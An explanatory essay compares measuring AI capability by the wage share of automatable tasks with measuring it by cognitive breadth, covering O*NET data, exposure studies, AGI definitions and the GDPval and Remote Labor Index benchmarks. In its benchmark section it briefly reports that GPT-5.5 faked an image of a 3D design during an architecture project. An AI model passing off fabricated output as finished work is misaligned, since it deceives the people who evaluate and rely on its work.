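# Measuring AI capability by the wage share of tasks or by cognitive breadth

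## Two ways to put a number on AI capability

Governments, companies and researchers often want to sum up what an AI system can do in a single number, and there are two main ways to get one. The economic measure, called the wage share of tasks, is the share of all current wages that employers pay for tasks AI could do. The psychological measure, called cognitive breadth, is how much of the range of human mental abilities the system matches, regardless of what those abilities earn on the market.

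Both numbers began as attempts to measure how close machines have come to human ability. They matter for safety because developers and regulators would like a general measure they can use to decide when a system needs stronger precautions. Some researchers doubt that any general measure can support that decision, and prefer to test for each danger directly.

### Jobs, tasks and the wage bill

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks, since a machine may take over some of them and leave the rest. For example, a bookkeeper records payments, chases late invoices and explains the accounts to the owner. Software that records payments perfectly may be no help in explaining the accounts.

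The standard list of tasks for the United States is the O*NET database, which the Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupations. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's guide *Task Statements*. A task is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67 percent and its average importance rating is at least 3.0. All other tasks are "supplemental". Much of this information comes from people who hold the jobs.

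Occupations are hard to compare when each has its own list of tasks, because two lists may describe the same activity in different words. *A Database for a Changing Economy* (National Research Council, 2010) recounts that critics made this complaint about an earlier government catalogue, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The newer database therefore also lists about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that apply across occupations, and a file links each activity to the tasks that require it. A researcher can judge once whether AI can do an activity and apply that judgement to every job that involves it.

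The wage bill is the total pay in an economy. To calculate it, you multiply the number of workers in each occupation by their average pay and add up the results. Suppose a town's only workers are 100 bookkeepers who earn $50,000 each and 20 surgeons who earn $300,000 each. The bookkeepers earn $5 million in total and the surgeons earn $6 million, so the wage bill is $11 million. Surgeons are one-sixth of the workers but account for more than half of the wage bill. Any measure based on the wage bill weights each hour of work by its pay in the same way, so it leaves out unpaid work.

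The O*NET files contain no wages, so researchers have to take employment and pay from other statistics. The files also don't show how much of a bookkeeper's salary pays for chasing invoices. They contain ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency, and researchers who want a wage share must choose a rule for converting these ratings into money.

### Abilities, test batteries and the general factor

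Psychologists divide the mind into abilities instead of dividing jobs into tasks. Their leading scheme, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, has three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, at the bottom. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one moved towards its design when they were revised in the late 1990s and 2000s.

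Such a test is a battery, a set of separate tests each designed to isolate one ability. In one test, a person might have to repeat back a string of digits, and in another, find the rule behind a series of shapes. The examiner compares each result with the scores of a large sample of people. This produces a cognitive profile, a list of separate scores that may be high for some abilities and low for others.

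The general factor comes from the correlations between tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even where the tests have little in common on the surface. Factor analysis, the statistical technique from which CHC theory grew, is a search for a small number of hidden dimensions that would produce the correlations. In the simplest version, a person's standardized score on a test is a sum:

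score = loading × *g* + remainder

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor. Each test has a fixed loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and the remainder covers everything else. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If several memory tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, the model should include a broad memory ability between *g* and those tests.

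The general factor therefore summarizes how members of a population differ, and it cannot be found from a single person's scores. AI models are another population and may differ from each other in other ways than people do, so a general factor among humans does not prove that one exists among AI models.

Researchers have applied both parts of this tradition to AI. Some give models a battery of tests covering about ten broad abilities and average the results. Others use existing benchmarks to estimate one underlying score per model, called a capability index.

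The two traditions overlap in the O*NET database, which rates occupations on the abilities they require as well as on their tasks, and includes 381 links between abilities and work activities. In principle, one could start from a cognitive profile and work out which jobs it should be enough for. It is uncertain how well this would work for a machine, because the ratings describe what human workers need.

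### Two lines of definition

Each number is based on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full scope of human intelligence. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Gubrud also required that such systems be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that they be usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. That last condition is about work rather than cognitive ability, so the earliest definition already contained the beginnings of both measures.

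Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition focused more on the mind, describing systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were created. The 2026 paper, which Legg co-wrote, turns the idea into a plan for measurement by testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults, and plotting where the system falls among them. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach, counting a system as AGI once it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They state outright that they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

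OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Before OpenAI was founded, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard, the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily hold.

The charter's definition of AGI soon mattered legally, because Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI gave it commercial rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs something more concrete than "most economically valuable work". In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest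 investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

A profit test is very different from a wage share because profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on what a system can do. If five companies sold equally able systems, competition could push prices down until none of them earned much, even if the systems could do every office job in the country. A company could also make $100 billion from a product that does only one popular thing well.

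The test did not last. From October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles the same month that put less weight on AGI than the company's charter had.

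By September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the term AGI was no longer tied to any test. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a threshold. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas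 a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Goertzel, who was using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark.

### How the definitions score

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) graded several families of AGI definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. He judged them by whether they could settle a public dispute over whether a given system is AGI. OpenAI's charter represents the economic family, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues represents the psychometric one.

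| Criterion | Economic family | Psychometric family |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability: does the definition yield a test whose result competent people would accept? | Partial. Measurement is possible in principle, but feasibility is hard to tell apart from adoption. | High. Others can repeat the standard test procedures. |
| Generality: does it require breadth across fields fixed in advance? | Partial. Whoever applies the definition chooses the occupations. | High. Earlier theory fixes the ten domains. |
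| Explicitness on autonomy: must the system act on its own? | Partial. The charter mentions autonomy but gives no condition to check. | Partial. It is unclear whether answers to prompts are enough. |
| Reference standard: better than whom? | Partial. The standard is a worker, at no stated level of quality or cost. | High. The standard is a well-educated adult, with population norms. |
| Stability: does the rule keep its meaning over time? | Partial. No record governs how the baseline of occupations may change. | Partial. The adaptation of tests and their weights remain open to choice. |

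The economic family gets "partial" on all five criteria, and the psychometric family gets "high" on three. Aguilera Briones also objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can replace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match human thought in areas with no labor market. He grants that the economic family measures the social consequence people care about, which is its main attraction.

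These grades are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that no independent raters have tried his criteria. The grades also apply to a single sentence in OpenAI's charter. A wage share calculated from the O*NET database would probably do better on generality and stability, since the list of occupations exists before anyone tests a model and the past releases are on file. The psychometric family's "high" for operationalizability means only that two examiners would get the same result. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether a memory test measures the same thing in a language model as in a person.

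His choice of purpose matters more. He graded definitions as rules for reaching a verdict, and he lists other purposes that would change the weights. A definition for forecasting should connect to measurable trends. A definition for "risk-gating", which means triggering protective action, should trigger that action early and can tolerate some false alarms. Those are the purposes that matter for safety, so a definition that does poorly in a contract dispute could still give useful warning.

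### Danger, thresholds and warning

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The usual examples are carrying out cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons and automating AI research. A safety threshold is a measured level at which a developer or government must add safeguards, limit release or stop.

The release of Astra involved both. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" cybersecurity threshold of its own safety framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it judged that the model might reach the threshold, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.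 OpenAI based these decisions on a judgement about one specific danger, while Brockman's remark about AGI was not tied to any test and led to no safeguards.

General measures can still be useful. A threshold for cyberattack covers only cyberattack, and people can write tests only for dangers they have thought of. A general number might rise ahead of many dangers at once, including some that nobody has listed. Whether it does depends on its predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts the outcome people use it to forecast. To psychologists, an entrance exam has predictive validity for university grades if applicants with higher scores later earn higher grades. The same exam may not predict who will drive safely. Likewise, the wage share and cognitive breadth may each forecast one danger well and another badly, so their validity has to be judged separately for each danger.

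The timing of a capability measure matters as much as its correlation with danger. Suppose a developer needs six months to build a safeguard against some misuse, and the measure reaches its alarm level in the same month that models become able to cause the harm. The measure would correlate perfectly with the danger, but the warning would come six months late. Alarms that come years too early are also a problem, because developers may stop responding after several false alarms.

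The cognitive researchers do not promise warnings of this kind. Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where people will use it, and that a full picture of a system includes its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. OpenAI's charter sentence sets a goal for a company and does not say when risks will arise. People still look to both kinds of number for guidance on safety, so it matters whether either can reveal danger early enough for people to act.

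## Rating how much of the wage bill AI could do

### The case for counting wages

Any list of tasks mixes important work with trivial work, so a measure of AI capability needs weights. Supporters of the wage share take these weights from the labor market, so researchers don't have to decide whether diagnosing a fault matters more than writing the invoice. The pay for a task reflects both how much employers value it and how hard it is to find someone who can do it.

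The wage share also has a natural end point, since 100 percent would mean that AI could do all the work that employers now pay people for. When models reach 100 percent on a benchmark, researchers usually write a harder one. The wage share also links capability to consequences. If it rises from 10 to 30 percent, AI has become able to do work that accounts for another fifth of all pay.

Korinek and Suh (2024) build an economic model of this idea in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for each. At any given time, either machines or people can do the tasks up to some threshold of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises as technology improves. AGI arrives when it passes the most complex task that people do, which is when the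 automated share of tasks reaches 100 percent.

In this model, the share can have large effects well before it reaches 100 percent. Suppose a unit of capital (machines) and a unit of labor do equal amounts of any automated task. The turning point for wages is then:

automated share = capital ÷ (capital + labor)

Below this share, people are scarce in the tasks only they can do, so their wages stay high. Above it, those tasks no longer occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With three units of capital for every unit of labor, this happens when machines can do 75 percent of tasks. That share rises if investors build more machines, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, wages always collapse at full automation, but they may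 rise forever if human work has no maximum complexity and enough hard tasks remain.

Forecasters use a similar quantity to study takeoff, a period in which AI progress or economic growth speeds up sharply. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model measures the time from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes a 2018 survey in which people at AI conferences gave even odds that AI would be able to automate 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years.

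The share of the wage bill that AI could do does not by itself determine how much the economy will grow. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) compares two recent models. In one, by Davidson and colleagues, automating 13 percent of the work in every sector is enough for explosive growth. In the other, by Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that machines cannot do hold back all the rest, and output gains only about 4 percent by 2040.

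### From a list of tasks to a percentage

To calculate a wage share, researchers need each occupation's wage bill, a weight for each of its tasks, and a rating between 0 and 1 for how much of each task AI could do. The weights within an occupation add up to 1. The formula is:

wage share = sum over occupations of [wage bill × sum over tasks of (task weight × AI rating)] ÷ total wage bill

Economists are one example, and Korinek and Suh list the five main tasks that the O*NET database gives for them. Suppose that 1,000 economists earn $100,000 each and that the tasks have the following made-up weights and ratings.

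| Task | Weight | AI rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study economic and statistical data | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Conduct research and publish the findings | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Compile and analyze data to explain events and forecast markets | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Supervise research and student projects | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Teach economics | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.675 |

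AI could do 67.5 percent of this occupation's work, or $67.5 million of its $100 million wage bill. Suppose the only other workers in the economy are 5,000 cooks who earn $30,000 each, and that AI could do 4 percent of their work. They add $150 million to the wage bill and $6 million to the part that AI could do. The wage share for the whole economy is $73.5 million out of $250 million, or 29.4 percent.

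Averaging the same ratings over workers instead of wages would give only 14.6 percent, because economists are few and well paid. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main exposure measures for real jobs and found that they consistently rate high-wage jobs as more exposed. A measure weighted by hours will therefore usually be lower than one weighted by wages, even with the same ratings.

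The two ratings of 0.5 have an even larger effect. If they stand for tasks that AI could do only with extra software, a strict researcher might count them as 0 and a generous one as 1. The economists' score would then be 45 or 90 percent. The example also treats teaching as one task, although teaching includes preparing slides, answering questions, grading and noticing when students are lost. AI may be good at some of these and bad at others, which a single rating doesn't show.

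### Where the ratings come from

Most ratings come from judgement. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Their main score gives a task 1 if the model could save that much time alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. Both figures are shares of workers above a threshold, not shares of wages.

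Under this kind of rating, the score could reach 100 percent while people still did half the work, because every task would count as exposed if AI halved the time it takes. The ratings are also old. Eloundou and colleagues assumed a text-only model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time. Many of the human ratings also covered work activities without naming the occupation, even though an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" can mean handling cash in a casino or confirming orders by email in an online shop.

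*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) takes a second approach, matching a catalogue of more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 151 million US workers use. It counts a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks. It then weights skills by their importance and by the wages and employment of the jobs that need them, so the index is a true wage share. AI adoption that is already visible, mostly in computing and technology, covers 2.2 percent of wage value, or about $211 billion. The full index, which adds administrative, financial and professional work, comes to 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion. The index leaves out robots, and because one demonstration in one setting is enough for a skill to count, it gives little information about how reliably AI could do the work.

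The third approach looks at what people already use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, publishes usage data in its Economic Index. Its paper *Labor market impacts* combines these data with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to calculate "observed exposure". A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. It gets full weight when Claude does the task on its own and half weight when Claude assists a person. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

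Observed use is hard evidence that people find AI worth using for a task, but it misses tasks that AI could do and nobody has given it. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave authorizing drug refills the top rating, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The data also cover only one company's products. Use doesn't prove success either. In January 2026, Anthropic began factoring in how often Claude succeeds at each task when calculating how much of a job it can do.

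Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated how much of their own work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical ratings. Over a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. About 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers, so the sample is far from typical. Researchers can also test AI directly on samples of paid work, as the benchmarks GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do.

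### Why the estimates run from 2 to 40 percent

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40.2 percent of US labor time goes to tasks within AI's reach, a much higher figure than the Iceberg Index's. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller pieces and had three language models rate each piece on three scales from 0 to 4. For example, they split "Diagnose and repair heating systems" into diagnosis, which needs judgement but no physical work, and repair, which needs less thought but skilled hands.

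The first scale rates a task's cognitive complexity. At level 1, someone could write a complete manual for the task. At level 2, a manual can only give guidelines, and the worker has to use judgement. Level 3 tasks need a specialist, and level 4 tasks produce new knowledge for other people to use. The second scale measures how much the task involves the physical world, and the third covers rules about who may do it. A task counts towards the 40.2 percent if its complexity is at most level 2, someone could do it entirely on a computer, and no law or professional standard prevents AI from doing it. Without the last condition, the figure is 44.7 percent.

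| Estimate | Result | Weighted by | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, visible adoption | 2.2% | Wages | Work in fields where AI adoption is already visible, mostly computing and technology |
| Chopra and colleagues, full index | 11.7% | Wages | Skills for which suitable AI tools exist |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% | Hours | Computer-based tasks, up to ordinary judgement, with no legal or professional barrier |
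| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, ignoring rules | 44.7% | Hours | The same tasks, plus those behind legal or professional barriers |

The definitions of what AI can do explain more of the gap between 11.7 and 40.2 percent than the difference in weights does. Chopra and colleagues look for existing tools, while Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask whether AI could halve the time a person spends on a task, which is a much easier condition to meet than doing the whole task. The weights probably do not explain the gap, because better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, so weighting by wages should raise the Iceberg Index.

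Small changes to the conditions also change the estimate substantially. It falls from 40.2 percent to 16.2 percent if it includes only tasks that have a complete manual, and rises to 50.5 percent if the original set is expanded to include tasks that require sensing or moving through the physical world. The date the estimate applies to is also unclear. The paper's abstract describes these tasks as within AI's current reach, but a results table puts the same threshold about a year away.

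The limit on complexity may already be out of date, because the same paper treats AI's results on research-level mathematics as a sign of specialist ability. But removing the limit would raise the share only slightly. Specialist work done entirely on a computer accounts for only about 4 percent of labor time, some of it behind legal or professional barriers, and discovery of every kind accounts for 0.1 percent. In the paper's projection for about 2030, which also counts some physical tasks, adding specialist work raises the share only from 65.3 to 67.6 percent. An AI system could therefore progress from making ordinary office judgements to making scientific discoveries while this measure rose by less than three points. Weighting by wages would make the rise somewhat larger, since specialists earn more, but they are still few. This is a serious weakness if the measure is used as a warning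 signal, because the abilities that most worry safety researchers may belong to small occupations.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of these ratings is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation of how much AI would raise productivity. He started with an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI. A study by Svanberg and colleagues had found that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. Multiplying the two figures gave him about 4.6 percent as the share of all tasks that companies could profitably automate.

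*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effect on tasks. The theorem implies that the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there. With a share of 4.6 percent and savings of about 14.4 percent, the gain is about 0.66 percent over ten years. Adjusting for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowers the estimate to about 0.53 percent.

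The 23 percent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras and custom hardware before it saves any money. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga object that the figure is little evidence about work done on a computer, where using AI may cost no more than a call to an existing model. Without the 23 percent factor, the gain would be about 2.9 percent, more than four times as large. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues more broadly that Acemoglu promises to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most.

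The calculation is now mainly of historical interest because it holds AI's abilities fixed at the level of early language models, but its method is still used. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's two factors but counts a whole job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

### How far the ratings agree

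Schaal had language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features that should make work easy or hard to automate, such as how much training data exists for it. His results correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, even though his instructions were completely different from theirs. Scores from different reasoning models correlated with each other at more than 0.8. He concludes that the method is robust.

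Yin, Vu and Persico reach the opposite conclusion in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*. They gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models agreed on as few as 57 percent of ratings. The choice of model also affected findings about jobs. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect of AI exposure was negative and significant with one model's ratings, but positive and insignificant with another's.

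Both results can be true, because a correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their level. If one model rated every task twice as high as another did, their scores would correlate perfectly, but one wage share would be double the other. Schaal's result therefore supports using the ratings to rank occupations. But a wage share, and any safety threshold based on it, depends on the level of the scores, which is where Yin and colleagues found the largest differences.

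Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried to reduce such differences by giving each of their three models the others' reasoning and having it rate the disputed tasks again. Across repeated runs, agreement rose from 75 to about 91 percent, but models that make the same mistake will still agree on a wrong answer.

Much of the agreement may arise because the early ratings mostly separate computer work from everything else. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga could correctly predict whether GPT-4 had rated a task as unexposed 81 percent of the time, using only whether the task involved the physical world. Adding how much thought the task needed did not improve the prediction. They also cite a comparison of seven exposure measures that agreed least about the most exposed occupations, which are the ones a forecaster would most want to identify. Measures from before the era of language models agree even less.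 One based on patents and another based on AI benchmarks correlated at only 0.31, according to Schaal.

Ratings also depend on the country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) rated the same tasks for 124 economies, asking whether current technology of any kind, including ordinary software and robots, could realistically take over some of the work there. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The ratings reflect local machinery, digital records and internet access as well as the technology itself. An AI model has the same abilities in both countries, so a measure that includes local conditions is useful for economic planning but less useful for judging what the model could do if misused.

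Disagreement between exposure measures does not always change the conclusions. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, repeated its labor market analyses with five exposure measures in *AI and Jobs* (2025) and got similar findings each time. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimated each occupation's exposure from how its employers' share prices move with growth in AI use, and found that existing measures explain less than 2 percent of the variation. But share prices reflect who investors expect to gain or lose from AI, rather than what AI can do.

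### What the ratings predict about jobs

Anthropic compared its measure with official US forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 points of observed exposure, an occupation's forecast growth was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings by Eloundou and colleagues showed no link to the forecasts. This comparison is weak support for the usage data because it compares one prediction with another. Anthropic also notes that the official forecasts have added little to a simple extension of past trends.

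Evidence of AI's effect on actual jobs is mixed. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this drop was barely statistically significant. Some may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior staff by 13 percent, while studies in Denmark found effects smaller than 1 percent. The Yale Budget Lab found no evidence that language models were affecting US employment or wages, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*.

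The capability ratings could still be right despite these results. A company may be slow to adopt a tool that works, or the law may require a person to sign off on the result. Cheaper work can also attract more customers, so a company may keep its staff even though AI does part of their jobs. Chopra and colleagues say their index does not predict job losses, and compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen. Anthropic cites an earlier measure, under which about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

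## Testing AI on samples of paid work

The ratings described so far record opinions about what AI could do. Researchers can get firmer evidence by giving an AI system work that clients or employers pay for and having people judge the result. Two such tests came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. In one, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's almost half the time, while in the other the best system produced acceptable work on only one project in 40.

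### GDPval

OpenAI built the first test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), to measure economically useful abilities before companies adopt them widely. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified at least 60 percent of its O*NET tasks as digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. They selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

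Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled AI and human work. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because output from xAI's model Grok occasionally included the model's name.

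The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work, and researchers often add ties to it. If graders always had to pick one, a model that did every task exactly as well as the expert would win about half the time, so a win rate of 50 percent does not mean that AI can do half the tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also asked experts to re-examine the GPT-5 work that had lost. Their most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker than the human version. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3 percent of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

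### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the second test mostly from projects that freelancers had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and removed work that did not suit a standard test, such as physical jobs and projects that require talking to the client. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

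After cleaning, the test had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

An AI system gets the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

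In the first results, an AI agent called Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5 percent. GPT-5's rate was 1.7 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI work and missing parts in 36 percent, and some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on borderline work. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would also agree 94 percent of the time.

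### Why the two tests disagreed

The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of file the AI had to produce. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, usually producing text or Microsoft Office files. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment in Excel. The Remote Labor Index has more work with images, sound and 3D models, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer. One project calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

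Models in 2025 were much weaker at this multimedia work than at text. Mazeika and colleagues found that many projects failed because the AI could not check its work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites. The AI's few successes included logos, sound editing, written reports and code for interactive charts.

Task length explains less of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results than it seems to. The index's projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that newer models did not fail more often on the index's longer projects. Models still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long jobs in minutes.

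Incomplete instructions cannot explain the gap, because both tests give the AI a complete brief and all the files it needs. This makes both tests easier than most jobs. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

Different pass standards probably explain part of the gap. GDPval graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so work slightly worse than an expert's can still win many comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, work with one serious flaw usually fails. The effect would reverse for very good work. An AI that exactly matched the professionals would pass nearly every project on the index but win only about half its GDPval comparisons, not counting ties.

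The first AI systems on the index also had a one-hour limit and lacked most of the software they needed. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the test's developers fixed these problems, so the early setup was probably not the main reason for the low scores.

### Results in 2026

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was winning or tying 74 percent of GDPval comparisons. Scores on the Remote Labor Index took longer to rise. Opus 4.6 scored 4.2 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give the Fable score as 16.1 percent, and Import AI dates it to July 2026.

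Some of this rise may come from better resources. The newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Models are also getting better at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

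Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human judges gave it 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D design. To catch this, a judge has to open the design file and look at the 3D design itself.

Several newer tests give AI less help or include harder work. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes irrelevant files with the useful ones. The top score on it in February 2026 was 30 percent. AA-Briefcase consists of projects that would take weeks, with information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's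 *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Epoch gave each of six AI models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, data center research and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help.

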